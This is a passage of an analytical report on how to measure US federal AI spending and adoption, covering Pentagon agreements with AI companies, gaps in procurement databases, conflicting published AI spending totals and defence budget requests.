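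OpenAI's agreement originally ran to June 15, 2026, but officials later extended it by a year and raised its value by one dollar, the only change to the money in the record. The extension is weak evidence that officials favored OpenAI, because it probably just matched the agreement's term to those of the other three companies. Anthropic described its award from the start as a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* listed a 2027 end date for it by August 2025. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*, the record for Google, also listed a 2027 end date by then, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015* gives xAI a two-year term. The July 2026 date in the announcements may have marked the end of a first stage.

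### What the agreements asked for

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news site The Intercept revealed far more about the work than about the money. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents about the four agreements. The companies agreed to provide access to their best models, develop prototypes, brief officials on likely advances in AI, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. The department would share test data and brief the companies on its operations. These terms resemble a research partnership more than a software rollout, and $2 million per company is a plausible starting price for such a partnership.

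Later versions of the agreements list additional deliverables, which the government redacted. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that allows the department to use its services on classified networks. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a modification labelled P00003, which asks for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely decline a request. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that the company rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed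 that the text was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the text was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is labelled as a draft.

The dispute is about the models' behaviour rather than money, and both sides accept that the agreement changed in February. More relevant to spending forecasts, the scope widened while the recorded obligation stayed at $2 million. OpenAI may be absorbing costs in the hope of a larger follow-on order, which the department could legally place without competition because the records list the original award as competed. The department may also be paying through other agreements or entering the money late. Defence contract data become public about 90 days after the event, and the department last changed OpenAI's record on March 31, 2026.

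Some evidence suggests that money flows through other agreements. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year other transaction agreement (OTA) with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this was 75% more than OpenAI had received under the well-known "$200 million" award. The agreement was too small for the daily list, and OTAs don't appear on USAspending.

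The larger agreements that followed are even harder to value. On May 1, 2026, the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), would supply AI for its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had released virtually no details of the contracts, beyond a term allowing any "lawful operational use". She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, a company that had not yet released an AI model. A list like this shows which suppliers are allowed to operate on the networks, but forecasters can't use it to estimate spending.

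### The end of Anthropic's award

Anthropic was not among the eight. It had refused to sign an amendment for classified networks unless the contract prohibited using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI signed its own amendment, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider. *The Republic* reported that the label would end Anthropic's contract of up to $200 million.

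Two courts then disagreed about the label. In late August, as the six months ran out, a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Anthropic had also filed a second case in the federal appeals court in Washington. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) described that case as separate and narrower. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was weighing its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Articles from early September that describe the label as overturned are therefore out of date.

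Anthropic lost the chance of up to $198 million in further orders, but the department had never committed that money. It had obligated $2 million at signing, so cancelling the award could remove at most that amount from federal obligation totals, and possibly nothing if Anthropic had already done the work. A tally of announced ceilings would have to drop by $200 million. The dispute matters much more for adoption than either figure suggests, because the military was apparently relying on Anthropic even though the company's best-known defence award had a recorded value of $2 million. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's models during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

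The company and the department disagreed over the terms of use, and their relationship collapsed in the eighth month of a two-year agreement. Forecasters who treat an award's ceiling as a range of possible spending usually consider slow orders or tight budgets rather than disputes like this one. OTAs may be especially prone to such disputes because the two sides write more of the terms themselves and can reopen them whenever the scope changes.

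### Orders to use more OTAs

The Trump administration wants more of these agreements. On March 6, 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make OTAs and a related method, commercial solutions openings, the default way to buy software. In April, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OTAs preference in defence purchases more generally.

The early data showed little response to the memo. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) concluded that the directive "appears stillborn". It counted 2,069 new OTAs and modifications from April to June 2025, 4.5% more than in the same months of 2024. Total spending rose from about $3.8 billion in the January to March quarter to about $4.0 billion in the next, as increases in the Air Force and Navy were partly offset by decreases in the Army, the Marine Corps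 and the defence agencies.

That was a harsh judgment after one full quarter, since GAO found that officials took one to 16 months to award the prototype OTAs it studied. But the figures for the full fiscal year, which ended six months after the memo, are similar. GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) describes spending as steady. The number of OTAs for information technology rose from 2,125 in fiscal year 2023 to 2,797 in 2025, but it rose less than half as much in 2025 as in 2024, before the order. Spending on AI was below its 2023 peak of $1.3 billion.

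The number of agreements has grown but spending has not, so the average agreement is smaller. GovWin attributes this to the department buying more ready-made commercial products, which cost less than custom development. If so, adoption could be rising while spending stays flat. But smaller agreements could equally mean that offices are running more small trials, and the totals aren't enough to tell which is happening. The totals also exclude any AI that the department has moved to standard contract vehicles, such as the Army's agreement with Palantir.

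The four frontier AI awards hardly affect these totals. They add up to $8 million, or 0.6% of what the department spent on AI through OTAs in the peak year, although they probably attracted more press coverage than the rest of that spending.

### Payment only from savings

The value of one recent OTA has almost no connection to spending. In September 2026, CDAO signed an agreement worth up to $100 million in its first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that creates and funds start-ups. Red Cell pays the initial costs, and its start-ups earn money only if they can prove that they have saved the department money (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*). In the firm's hypothetical example, a start-up's AI agent for audits allows the Air Force to cancel expensive consulting contracts. The start-up would keep a percentage of the savings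 and could then sell the Air Force further services.

If the start-ups save nothing, the department pays nothing and never obligates the $100 million. If they succeed, total spending should fall. If their share of the savings were 20% (an invented figure), they would have to cut $500 million from the department's other contracts to earn the full $100 million. An analyst who measures adoption by spending would then record a net drop of $400 million in a year when the department relied more on AI.

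Payment may also come later than in an ordinary purchase. Red Cell says its companies will provide services free until the savings arrive, so staff could use a tool for months before any payment appears. The cancelled consulting contracts might be the first public sign that the tool works. They would appear in the database as deobligations by another office, with no mention of AI.

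## Official obligation records and the AI totals built from them

The Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the US government's main record of what it buys, includes both new and cancelled contracts. Agencies reported about $755 billion of obligations to it in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025). The public can search the contract records on SAM.gov, a government site for contractors, or use USAspending, which combines a copy of them with data from the agencies' accounting systems. Most published totals of federal AI spending start from these records, but totals for overlapping years can differ by a factor of four or more.

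### What one record holds

Whenever an agency signs a contract, places an order or changes either one, an official files a new record in FPDS instead of updating a running account. Each record appears as a row in a download, with the contract number, date, supplier, a short description, codes for the industry and product type, and several amounts. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FPDS and publishes a dictionary of the fields for OTAs. Ordinary contracts use the same three main amounts as OTAs.

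| Field | What officials enter |
|---|---|
| Action obligation | The money this action commits, with a minus sign if it takes money back |
| Base and exercised options value | The value including the options used so far, or current value |
| Base and all options value | The value if the government uses every option, or potential award value |

For a modification, officials enter only the change. If an agency adds $2 million to a $10 million contract, the new row shows $2 million, so the latest row alone understates the contract. Records of contract vehicles have a fourth amount, the "total estimated order value", according to the FPDS manual.

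### Adding up one contract

The hypothetical agency from earlier, which signed a $100 million IDIQ contract, ordered 2,000 accounts and then cut the order to 1,500, would have three rows.

| Action | Action obligation | Change in potential value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract vehicle | $0 | $100 million |
| Order 2,000 accounts | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cut the order to 1,500 accounts | −$1 million | −$1 million |

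The obligation total is $4 million. To reach it, a forecaster has to find the vehicle, every order that refers to it and every modification, and then add up the action obligations, including the negative ones. A search for the vehicle's number alone could return $0. Counting only the original order gives $5 million. Adding up the potential values gives $104 million, which double-counts the order because it already counts against the $100 million ceiling.

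Deobligations matter even more in annual totals, because FPDS assigns each action to the fiscal year in which officials sign it. If the agency placed the order in fiscal year 2027 and reduced it in 2028, the 2027 total would stay at $5 million and the 2028 total would fall by $1 million. An annual AI total is new commitments minus reductions to older ones, so a year of heavy reductions can hide growth in new purchases. A negative row isn't always a bad sign for the product, since officials also take back money left over when work ends. The field that gives the reason for a modification helps distinguish these cases from cancellations.

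Corrections may also alter figures for earlier fiscal years, according to FPDS's *DoD Data Availability*, so the same search run a year later may return a different total. Any total should therefore be reported with its download date.

### Late, secret and small purchases

FPDS publishes defence contract data after 90 days, while civilian contracts usually reach USAspending within five days. A download on December 5, 2026 would include civilian contracts from late November but defence contracts only up to about September 6. It would miss most defence contracts from the last month of the fiscal year, when agencies often hurry to commit expiring money. A monthly chart would show defence AI purchases falling sharply in the autumn even if they were growing. The delay doesn't affect the totals for whole accounts, according to *About the Data*, the official notes to USAspending, so a forecaster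 can see quite early how much a department has committed from an account, but not which companies received it.

The contract search covers only unclassified actions above a small-purchase threshold, which was $10,000 in 2022, so an office that spends $9,000 a year on chatbot subscriptions need not appear in it. FAS's *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database* describes how, in the 2000s, the Defense Department let the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a counterintelligence office keep even their unclassified contracts out of the public database, after the agencies argued that publishing them could endanger their operations. That decision is old, but the geospatial agency analyses satellite images, which makes it an obvious buyer of AI, and a low total for it would be weak evidence that it buys little.

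GAO found that 34 of the 70 agencies that reported to FPDS for fiscal year 2023 had not confirmed completing the required check of their data, but those agencies accounted for only 0.26% of the obligations. Errors at the Defense Department matter far more for AI totals, and as of August 2026 the department had not fully acted on GAO's recommendation about the Navy's data.

### Subcontracts

AI companies often sell through a reseller, a cloud provider or a larger contractor, and the main record then names only that intermediary. Companies with federal contracts must report subcontracts of $30,000 or more to SAM.gov, but many don't. GAO estimated that about 70% of awards for small-business research had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but it found subcontract information on USAspending for only 10% of those it reviewed, according to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026),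 a GAO official's testimony to the Senate.

Subcontract data isn't reliable either. GAO found one "subaward" of $1 quintillion. According to the official notes, companies often reported all their earlier subcontracts again each month, and the duplicates sometimes added up to more than the main contract. SAM.gov took over subcontract reporting in March 2025 with new controls that should prevent this, so a company's subcontract income could seem to fall in 2025 just because the duplicates stopped.

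### OTAs and USAspending

USAspending omits most OTAs. Arkin reports that the Defense Department entered $77.5 billion of them in SAM.gov for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 but not in USAspending. GAO's *USAspending.gov Data Completeness* found that the FPDS module for OTAs doesn't feed USAspending, and that the two offices in charge disagreed about the law. The Office of Management and Budget advised agencies to report each OTA as whatever kind of funding it most resembled, while the Treasury thought agencies shouldn't report OTAs there at all because the law that created the site doesn't mention them. Some agencies seem to report theirs, but USAspending has no label for OTAs, so nobody can reliably separate them.

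In 2026 Congress passed the *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* and sent it to the president, according to *Senate Unanimously Passes Ernst's Bipartisan Stop Secret Spending Act*, from Senator Joni Ernst's office. The act requires agencies to report OTAs to USAspending. Once they comply, the defence AI spending recorded on the site could jump without any new purchases.

Payment data comes from accounting systems, and USAspending matches it to contract records through a shared identifier. When the identifiers don't match, the contract has no payment data. GAO found this problem in contract and grant records worth more than $1.2 trillion for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. Agencies also didn't have to report payments for every award until fiscal year 2022. If a contract shows no outlays on USAspending, the agency may still have paid.

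### AI inside larger purchases

FPDS has no standard field for the amount of a purchase that goes to AI. Suppose an agency renews its office software for $40 million and the new version includes an AI assistant. The record might carry a code for software and the description "license renewal". It would not show that thousands of staff had gained access to AI, or what share of the $40 million paid for it. Searches also overcount when they include the full value of a large engineering contract that mentions AI once.

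Industry codes are too broad to identify AI contracts. In the first Brookings Institution count of AI contracts, over 95% of the money fell under professional, scientific and technical services, a category that also includes engineering and legal work. Searches for AI therefore rely on the description field, but according to the official notes, some descriptions consist of administrative codes instead of words or contain no meaningful information.

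### The move to SAM.gov

GSA switched off FPDS's public search tool on February 24, 2026 and now sends people to SAM.gov, where they need a free account to see results. GSA suggested USAspending for people who didn't want an account (*FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026*, 2026). USAspending works for ordinary contracts but does not show most OTAs, including most of those for frontier AI.

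The same notice said that all FPDS data had moved, but GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* lists NASA-specific awards as an exception. Users have to look those up in another part of SAM.gov or through FPDS's advanced search. FPDS still exists behind the new site, and GSA expects to retire it fully in fiscal year 2029.

GSA is also replacing the old data feed that many private trackers relied on. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, updated in August 2026, said the feed would close before the end of that fiscal year. The feed carried automatic totals of the amounts in each OTA, which were available nowhere else, according to GSA's dictionary. Its replacement adds deleted contracts, which may explain why an old total no longer adds up. A sudden break in a private tracker's numbers in 2026 may come from the change of feed rather than from the government buying less.

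### How OpenAI's largest award went unnoticed

Several of these gaps applied to OpenAI's $3.5 million OTA with U.S. Cyber Command, signed in October 2025. It was too small for the daily contract list and missing from USAspending, and the 90-day delay kept it out of public data until about January 2026. In late February, GSA closed the FPDS search that didn't require an account.

Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* discussed the contract in the spring. The only earlier discussion Poulson found was a LinkedIn post from about a week before by Procure.FYI, a procurement analysis company. The contract had received little notice even though it involved OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government, and journalists had spent weeks covering OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with the military.

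Meanwhile, official databases contained two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI. A security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, had inserted them to demonstrate a weakness, and says he reported the weakness to GSA's inspector general in 2025. Someone who looked up OpenAI on official sites could have found the two fake payments and missed the real one. Poulson had earlier found a fake $1 billion subcontract from Palantir to itself, which officials later removed. An unusual payment to a well-known AI company needs a second source, such as the record of the main contract.

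The agreement's description, "AI platform training", is too short to show whether it means teaching staff to use an AI system. If it does, the agreement is better evidence of adoption than many larger purchases, since an agency has little reason to train people on software it doesn't plan to use.

### The Brookings total, year by year

The best-known count of federal AI purchases comes from studies by Larson and colleagues and by Denford and colleagues, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The researchers count contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, using data compiled by the company Leadership Connect. Obligations under the three groups of contracts were $261 million, $675 million and $7.2 billion, which looks like modest growth followed by a much larger jump.

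But the groups cover periods of very different lengths. The table converts them to annual rates, using the dates in Denford and colleagues.

| Contracts signed | Length | New contracts per month | Obligated per year | Potential value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 63 months | 7 | $50 million | $68 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 months | 24 | $405 million | $2.7 billion |
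| September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 months | 58 | $2.9 billion | $36.7 billion |

The annual rate of obligations rose about eightfold and then about sevenfold. Most of the last period's jump in total obligations disappears in the annual rates because the second group had only 20 months to build up its total. For potential value, the totals rose 13-fold and then 20-fold, but the annual rates rose 40-fold and then 13-fold, so the larger increase comes first instead of second.

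The growth estimate depends on which dates are right. Larson and colleagues gave the first group five years, ending in August 2022, and the second group one year. On those dates, annual obligations rose from $52 million to $675 million and then to about $2.8 billion, so growth slowed from 13-fold to fourfold. The data don't show whether growth held steady or slowed, but neither set of dates supports the claim that it accelerated.

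Each group contains only contracts that were new at the time, so the rates also don't measure the government's annual AI spending. The 2026 study repeats the older totals of $261 million and $675 million unchanged, so money that agencies later added to those contracts appears to be missing. The study describes the $7.2 billion as part of "the 2026 budget", but that figure comes from 30 months of contracts, and treating it as one year's spending would overstate the annual rate by a factor of 2.5.

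### An uncertain starting point

Brookings first published a much higher figure than the $261 million baseline. Its 2022 study, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, found 663 contracts over five years, with more than $1 billion in the professional and technical services category alone. The first group in the later studies has only 472 contracts, and the original $1 billion is nearly three times even that group's potential value. Neither follow-up explains the drop.

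If the baseline is $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, the rise to $405 million a year is a doubling instead of an eightfold increase. The original count also left money out, since only 504 of the 663 contracts had a dollar value.

A search for "AI" probably picked up some contracts in the first group because of the suppliers' names. AI Solutions, an aerospace engineering firm that works mainly for NASA, had the most contracts in that group, with 69 of 472 (15%), and AI Signal Research had the highest potential value. In the second group, no supplier had more than four contracts. If some of the baseline contracts were not for AI, real growth was faster than the published figures suggest.

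Later articles have added arithmetic errors. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that obligations rose 966% between 2024 and 2026, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. That percentage is correct for a starting value of $675 million, but $355 million is the potential value of the first group. From $355 million, the increase would be about 1,900%. The article also gives contract counts of 472, 961 and 1,743. The 961 combines the first two groups, while the 1,743 covers only the third, so contract growth looks about half as fast as it was.

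The 2026 study also misstates the growth in the Defense Department's potential value. It gives 1,605%, a figure that IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* repeats, but the rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000%. Readers can find all these errors by recalculating the percentages from the dollar amounts.

### What the largest vehicles do to the total

A few large contract vehicles can produce much of the fall in the obligated share of potential value, from 74% to 15% and then 8%, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the government is buying a smaller share of what it announces.

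The Army's agreements with Palantir and Anduril have ceilings of $10 billion and $20 billion. Whether the Brookings total includes them depends partly on the wording of their descriptions. The Anduril contract is less likely to be included because the Army signed it on March 13, 2026. With the 90-day delay, its FPDS record would have become public around June 11, after the Brookings study appeared on May 18. The calculation below shows how much either agreement could matter if it is in the total.

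| Potential value | Amount | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | $91.8 billion | 8% |
| Without one $10 billion vehicle | $81.8 billion | 9% |
| Without a $10 billion and a $20 billion vehicle | $61.8 billion | 12% |

Two records out of 1,743 could thus account for a third of the total. Removing them would bring the obligated share most of the way back to its 2023 level, if FPDS records money for orders separately from the vehicles, as in the invented example. SHIELD, the missile-defence vehicle, has a shared ceiling of $151 billion, which is larger than the whole Brookings total, so the count can't include even one SHIELD contract at its full recorded ceiling. A slightly different search that included one would more than double the total.

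Civilian agencies are a useful check because they have no contract vehicles on this scale. The Defense Department holds 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for civilian agencies. That is roughly $400 million a year, compared with about $140 million a year in the second group. So civilian potential value roughly tripled, while the defence figure rose 14-fold. Tripling is still fast, but it is much closer to what one would expect of a new technology moving from trials into ordinary budgets.

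A more serious problem with the 15% share is that the figures behind it conflict. The 251 contracts for which Larson and colleagues found no obligations have a combined potential value of $4.14 billion, which leaves only about $420 million for the other 238. Yet all $675 million of obligations must belong to those 238 contracts. Agencies can't normally obligate more to a contract than its potential value, so at least some of the figures are wrong. Officials may have added money to contracts without updating the potential value, or the $675 million may include money from the older contracts. The share is therefore too unreliable to show how quickly agencies turn contract ceilings into orders.

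The 251 contracts may also have more money committed to them than the totals show. If a vehicle's description mentions AI but the descriptions of its orders don't, a keyword search counts the vehicle's whole ceiling and none of the money obligated through its orders. In the invented example, that would add $100 million of potential value and $0 of obligations, although the agency had committed $4 million. If only the order mentioned AI, the same purchase would add $4 million to both potential value and obligations. The obligated share would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, even though the agency bought the same thing.

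### Deltek and the AI Index

Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) also starts from FPDS. Deltek, the company behind GovWin IQ, sells market research to government contractors. It found $5.6 billion of AI obligations over three fiscal years, or about $1.9 billion a year, more than four times the $405 million a year in the Brookings group that covers much of the same period.

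Deltek's total includes orders under existing contract vehicles, including $3.5 billion that agencies placed through Alliant 2, GSA's government-wide vehicle for information technology services. A search limited to new contracts with "AI" in the description could miss many such orders. But Deltek doesn't explain how it decides that an order is for AI, and its total may also include more ordinary software work than the narrower search would.

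The growth rates differ even more than the totals. Deltek found that obligations were only 6% higher in fiscal year 2024 than in 2022. They peaked in 2023, when the Defense Department placed additional orders under two programmes for business operations and decision support. Deltek's figures imply that the 2022 total was below about $1.8 billion and the 2023 total above about $1.9 billion. Brookings' annual rate rose sevenfold from the group ending in September 2023 to the group starting then, in the middle of Deltek's period.

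Both could be right if most of the increase in the Brookings count came after September 2024, when Deltek's data end. Chatbots and similar systems were spreading quickly in those years, and the Army signed its Palantir agreement in 2025. But officials and companies also had more reason to put "AI" in descriptions of software the government had been buying for years. A keyword count can't distinguish those purchases from new ones, and some of the sevenfold rise is probably relabelling.

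The two counts also differ on who benefits. Denford and colleagues reported that large, established suppliers now dominate. In Deltek's data, obligations to small businesses rose from $554 million to $740 million between 2022 and 2024. That $186 million increase is larger than the increase in total obligations, so obligations to bigger firms must have fallen. The measures differ because Brookings looked at which companies hold the most contract value, which includes large companies' unused ceilings. Deltek's measure is the better guide to which companies will receive money next year, though its data are now two years old.

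The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts US public investment in AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that the cumulative total rose sharply after 2020, so recent years must be well above that average.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Total | Average per year |
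|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, second group | New contracts that mention AI | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $405 million |
| Brookings, third group | New contracts that mention AI | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Deltek | Money obligated on AI contracts and orders | Fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | $5.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Stanford HAI | AI contracts and grants | 2013 to 2024 | $20.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

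The similar averages in the last two rows are a coincidence, since one covers three recent years, while the other covers twelve and includes grants. A grant usually pays a university or company to do research, and the government may never use the result. The Stanford total is a reasonable measure of federal support for AI as a field, but it's the weakest evidence of the four that agencies are adopting AI.

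All of these amounts are small compared with everything the government buys. Even $2.9 billion a year is about 0.4% of the obligations in FPDS, so a modest change in how officials describe ordinary software contracts could move the AI total by billions of dollars.

### Which trends hold up

Defence agencies account for most of the money in every count that separates them from civilian agencies, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the measure. The Defense Department had 87% of contract value in the main category of Brookings' 2022 count and 98.9% of potential value in 2026. In Deltek's data, defence accounts for 72% of obligations. Civilian agencies look like a "rounding error" only when the total includes unused contract ceilings. They committed $1.6 billion over three years in Deltek's data, and their obligations grew 20% while defence obligations grew 1%.

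Federal AI spending is also clearly higher than it was before 2020, in both the Brookings and the Stanford data. The number of agencies with AI contracts rose from 17 to 23 and then to 28 in the Brookings groups, and giant contract vehicles can't distort that count. The increase is still weak evidence that AI is spreading across agencies, because the three newcomers that Denford and colleagues name each had one contract worth less than $300,000. They suggested that the Smithsonian dropped off the list because its only contract was cancelled, but their data cover only new contracts, so it would also have dropped off if it had signed nothing new.

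The pace since 2024 matters most to forecasters and is the hardest to determine. Only the Brookings count extends into 2026, and it is the most sensitive to changes in wording. Deltek warned in May 2025 that agency reorganizations and contract terminations made recent data hard to interpret. AI spending through OTAs has fallen since 2023, but some purchases may have moved to standard contracts.

A forecaster could avoid the keyword problem by choosing ten companies that sell mainly AI and adding up every obligation to them by fiscal year, including OTAs and deobligations but not ceilings. Relabelling couldn't inflate that total, because it wouldn't depend on descriptions. The total would still miss what the companies sell through resellers and the AI that large contractors build themselves, so it would work better for measuring growth than for estimating the full amount.

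## Budget requests and the money that followed

A budget request often appears a year or more before contract records, which start only when an agency has money to commit. The request is therefore the first official figure for what a department wants to fund. In April 2026 the Department of Defense requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. By mid-November 2026, seven weeks into fiscal year 2027, Congress had provided none of the increase.

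### What a request is evidence of

A request shows what officials wanted when they wrote it and what the White House was willing to defend. It is better evidence when officials had to give up something else to make it. Asking for more drones within the annual budget usually means accepting less of something else, while a request outside it involves less of a trade-off. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the annual budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate law that Congress had not yet written.

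The rise from $225.9 million to $1 billion is therefore the firmer sign of commitment, although $1 billion is only 2% of the headline figure. Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller (its chief financial officer), told reporters that officials had put "a lot of high priority things" in the separate request. He said the department would have more freedom over when to commit that money, and that drone technology was changing quickly. Those are sensible reasons, but they don't make the department more likely to receive the money.

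### How closely the total follows the request

Congress has recently given the department as a whole close to what the president requested. The sums provided in the first and third rows below come from the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the main summary of the 2027 budget. The requests in those rows come from a news page of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing and from Breaking Defense (2025). For research, the request comes from C4ISRNET (2024) and the sum provided comes from Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*.

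| Fiscal year | What the sums cover | Requested | Provided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Annual budget, whole department | $849.8 billion | $848.3 billion | −0.2% |
| 2025 | Research and development | $143.2 billion | $141.4 billion | −1.3% |
| 2026 | Whole department, with one-off money | $961.6 billion | $1,009.1 billion | +4.9% |

Two years is a short record, and the 2025 total matched the request partly because a 2023 law capped defence spending and the department wrote its request to fit the cap. The total matched even though the department operated under a continuing resolution for all of 2025. If the department leaves 1.8% of the 2025 money unspent, its rate from 2009 to 2019, it will spend about $833 billion, or 98% of the request.

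That 98% is a reasonable base rate for the whole department but a poor one for a single programme, because Congress moves money between programmes without changing the total much. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total only $25 million below the president's request of $1.07 trillion. But the committee added $92 billion to areas it considers critical, including munitions and drones, so it must have cut about as much elsewhere.

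The House committee's bill shows how much funding for individual programmes can change. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service and cover only the annual budget.

| Programme | Requested for 2027 | House appropriators' bill |
|---|---|---|
| E-7 radar aircraft | $0 | $1.55 billion |
| Black Hawk helicopters | $0.07 billion | $0.69 billion |
| XM30 combat vehicle | $0.84 billion | $0.32 billion |
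| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside fighter jets | $2.58 billion | $2.54 billion |
| MQ-25 refuelling drone | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |

The two drone programmes received close to the amounts requested, which is mildly encouraging for autonomy requests in the annual budget. But both are established aircraft programmes, and funding for a new office with a vaguer plan is probably easier to cut.

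### Changes after the appropriation

The department can also ask to move money between accounts during the year, and Congress can refuse. *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* (Novelly, 2026) describes an attempt in June 2026 to fund the E-7 this way. The House accepted a transfer from classified Air Force funds and stopped one from the Navy. The department had asked for no money to buy the E-7 in 2027, so a forecaster reading only that request would have expected the programme to end.

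Funding for AI purchases can rise or fall in the same way. The "Funding Palantir" memo named no account, so some of the money will probably come from programmes that were expected to keep it.

Budget delays disrupt software purchases more because agencies often make them with operations money that expires after one year. If a continuing resolution lasts until March, an office has about six months to sign a new software contract before that money expires, while an office with two-year research money can wait longer.

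### Why the AI and autonomy requests are not one series

The published requests seem to show explosive growth.

| Fiscal year | Requested | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | DAWG |
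| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI, together with joint command and control |

The Department of Defense (2023) budget release lists $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 and, separately, $1.4 billion for linking the services' command networks. Both figures were the same in 2025. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programmes the $1.8 billion for 2025 covered, officials could not immediately list them all.

*Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, from the market researchers at GovWin IQ, found $20.9 billion for programmes related to AI and machine learning in the 2025 request, nearly 12 times the official figure. A programme can be related to AI while spending most of its money on other things, so the larger number is probably too high for AI itself. Neither count grew much, however. From 2024 to 2025, GovWin's total rose by only $25 million, and the official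 one did not rise.

The 2026 figure uses a new definition. The department had never separated autonomy into its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. About $12 billion of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aircraft and $1.7 billion for surface vessels. The category also includes remotely operated vehicles, which may have a human pilot and no AI. The rise from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion comes largely from counting whole drones and boats, many of which the department would have bought anyway.

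No single source shows what Congress provided for the $13.4 billion request. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the money was scattered across documents for hundreds of separate programmes, and Congress funds each line separately. A forecaster can trace one line through successive budget books, each of which normally gives the new request, the sum enacted for the current year and the actual sum for the year before. The books for 2026, 2027 and 2028 together should therefore show what happened to a 2026 request. In the figures for the whole department, even the "actual" column shows the money that Congress made available rather than payments to companies.

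For 2027 the department merged its AI and command-and-control budget lines and requested $58.5 billion for them. Of this, $46.0 billion is for computing infrastructure, such as government-owned data centres, which the department would share with intelligence agencies. The remaining $12.5 billion is most comparable to the two separate lines in 2024, which totalled $3.2 billion. This comparison suggests growth of up to four times in three years, but it is a rough estimate because officials could not fully explain what the old AI figure contained.

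The part of the 2027 request closest to adoption is $6.8 billion, or 12% of the headline figure, for putting AI into platforms, systems and everyday work. Another $2.3 billion is for Maven and a related targeting network.

Nearly all of the increase in autonomy requests from 2026 to 2027 comes from a one-off plan called Drone Dominance, which Congress might not fund. The plan accounts for $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion requested for 2027. The remaining $14.8 billion is only 10% more than the $13.4 billion requested for 2026. A reader who compared only the two totals would conclude that autonomy spending was quadrupling.

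### Similar totals with different contents

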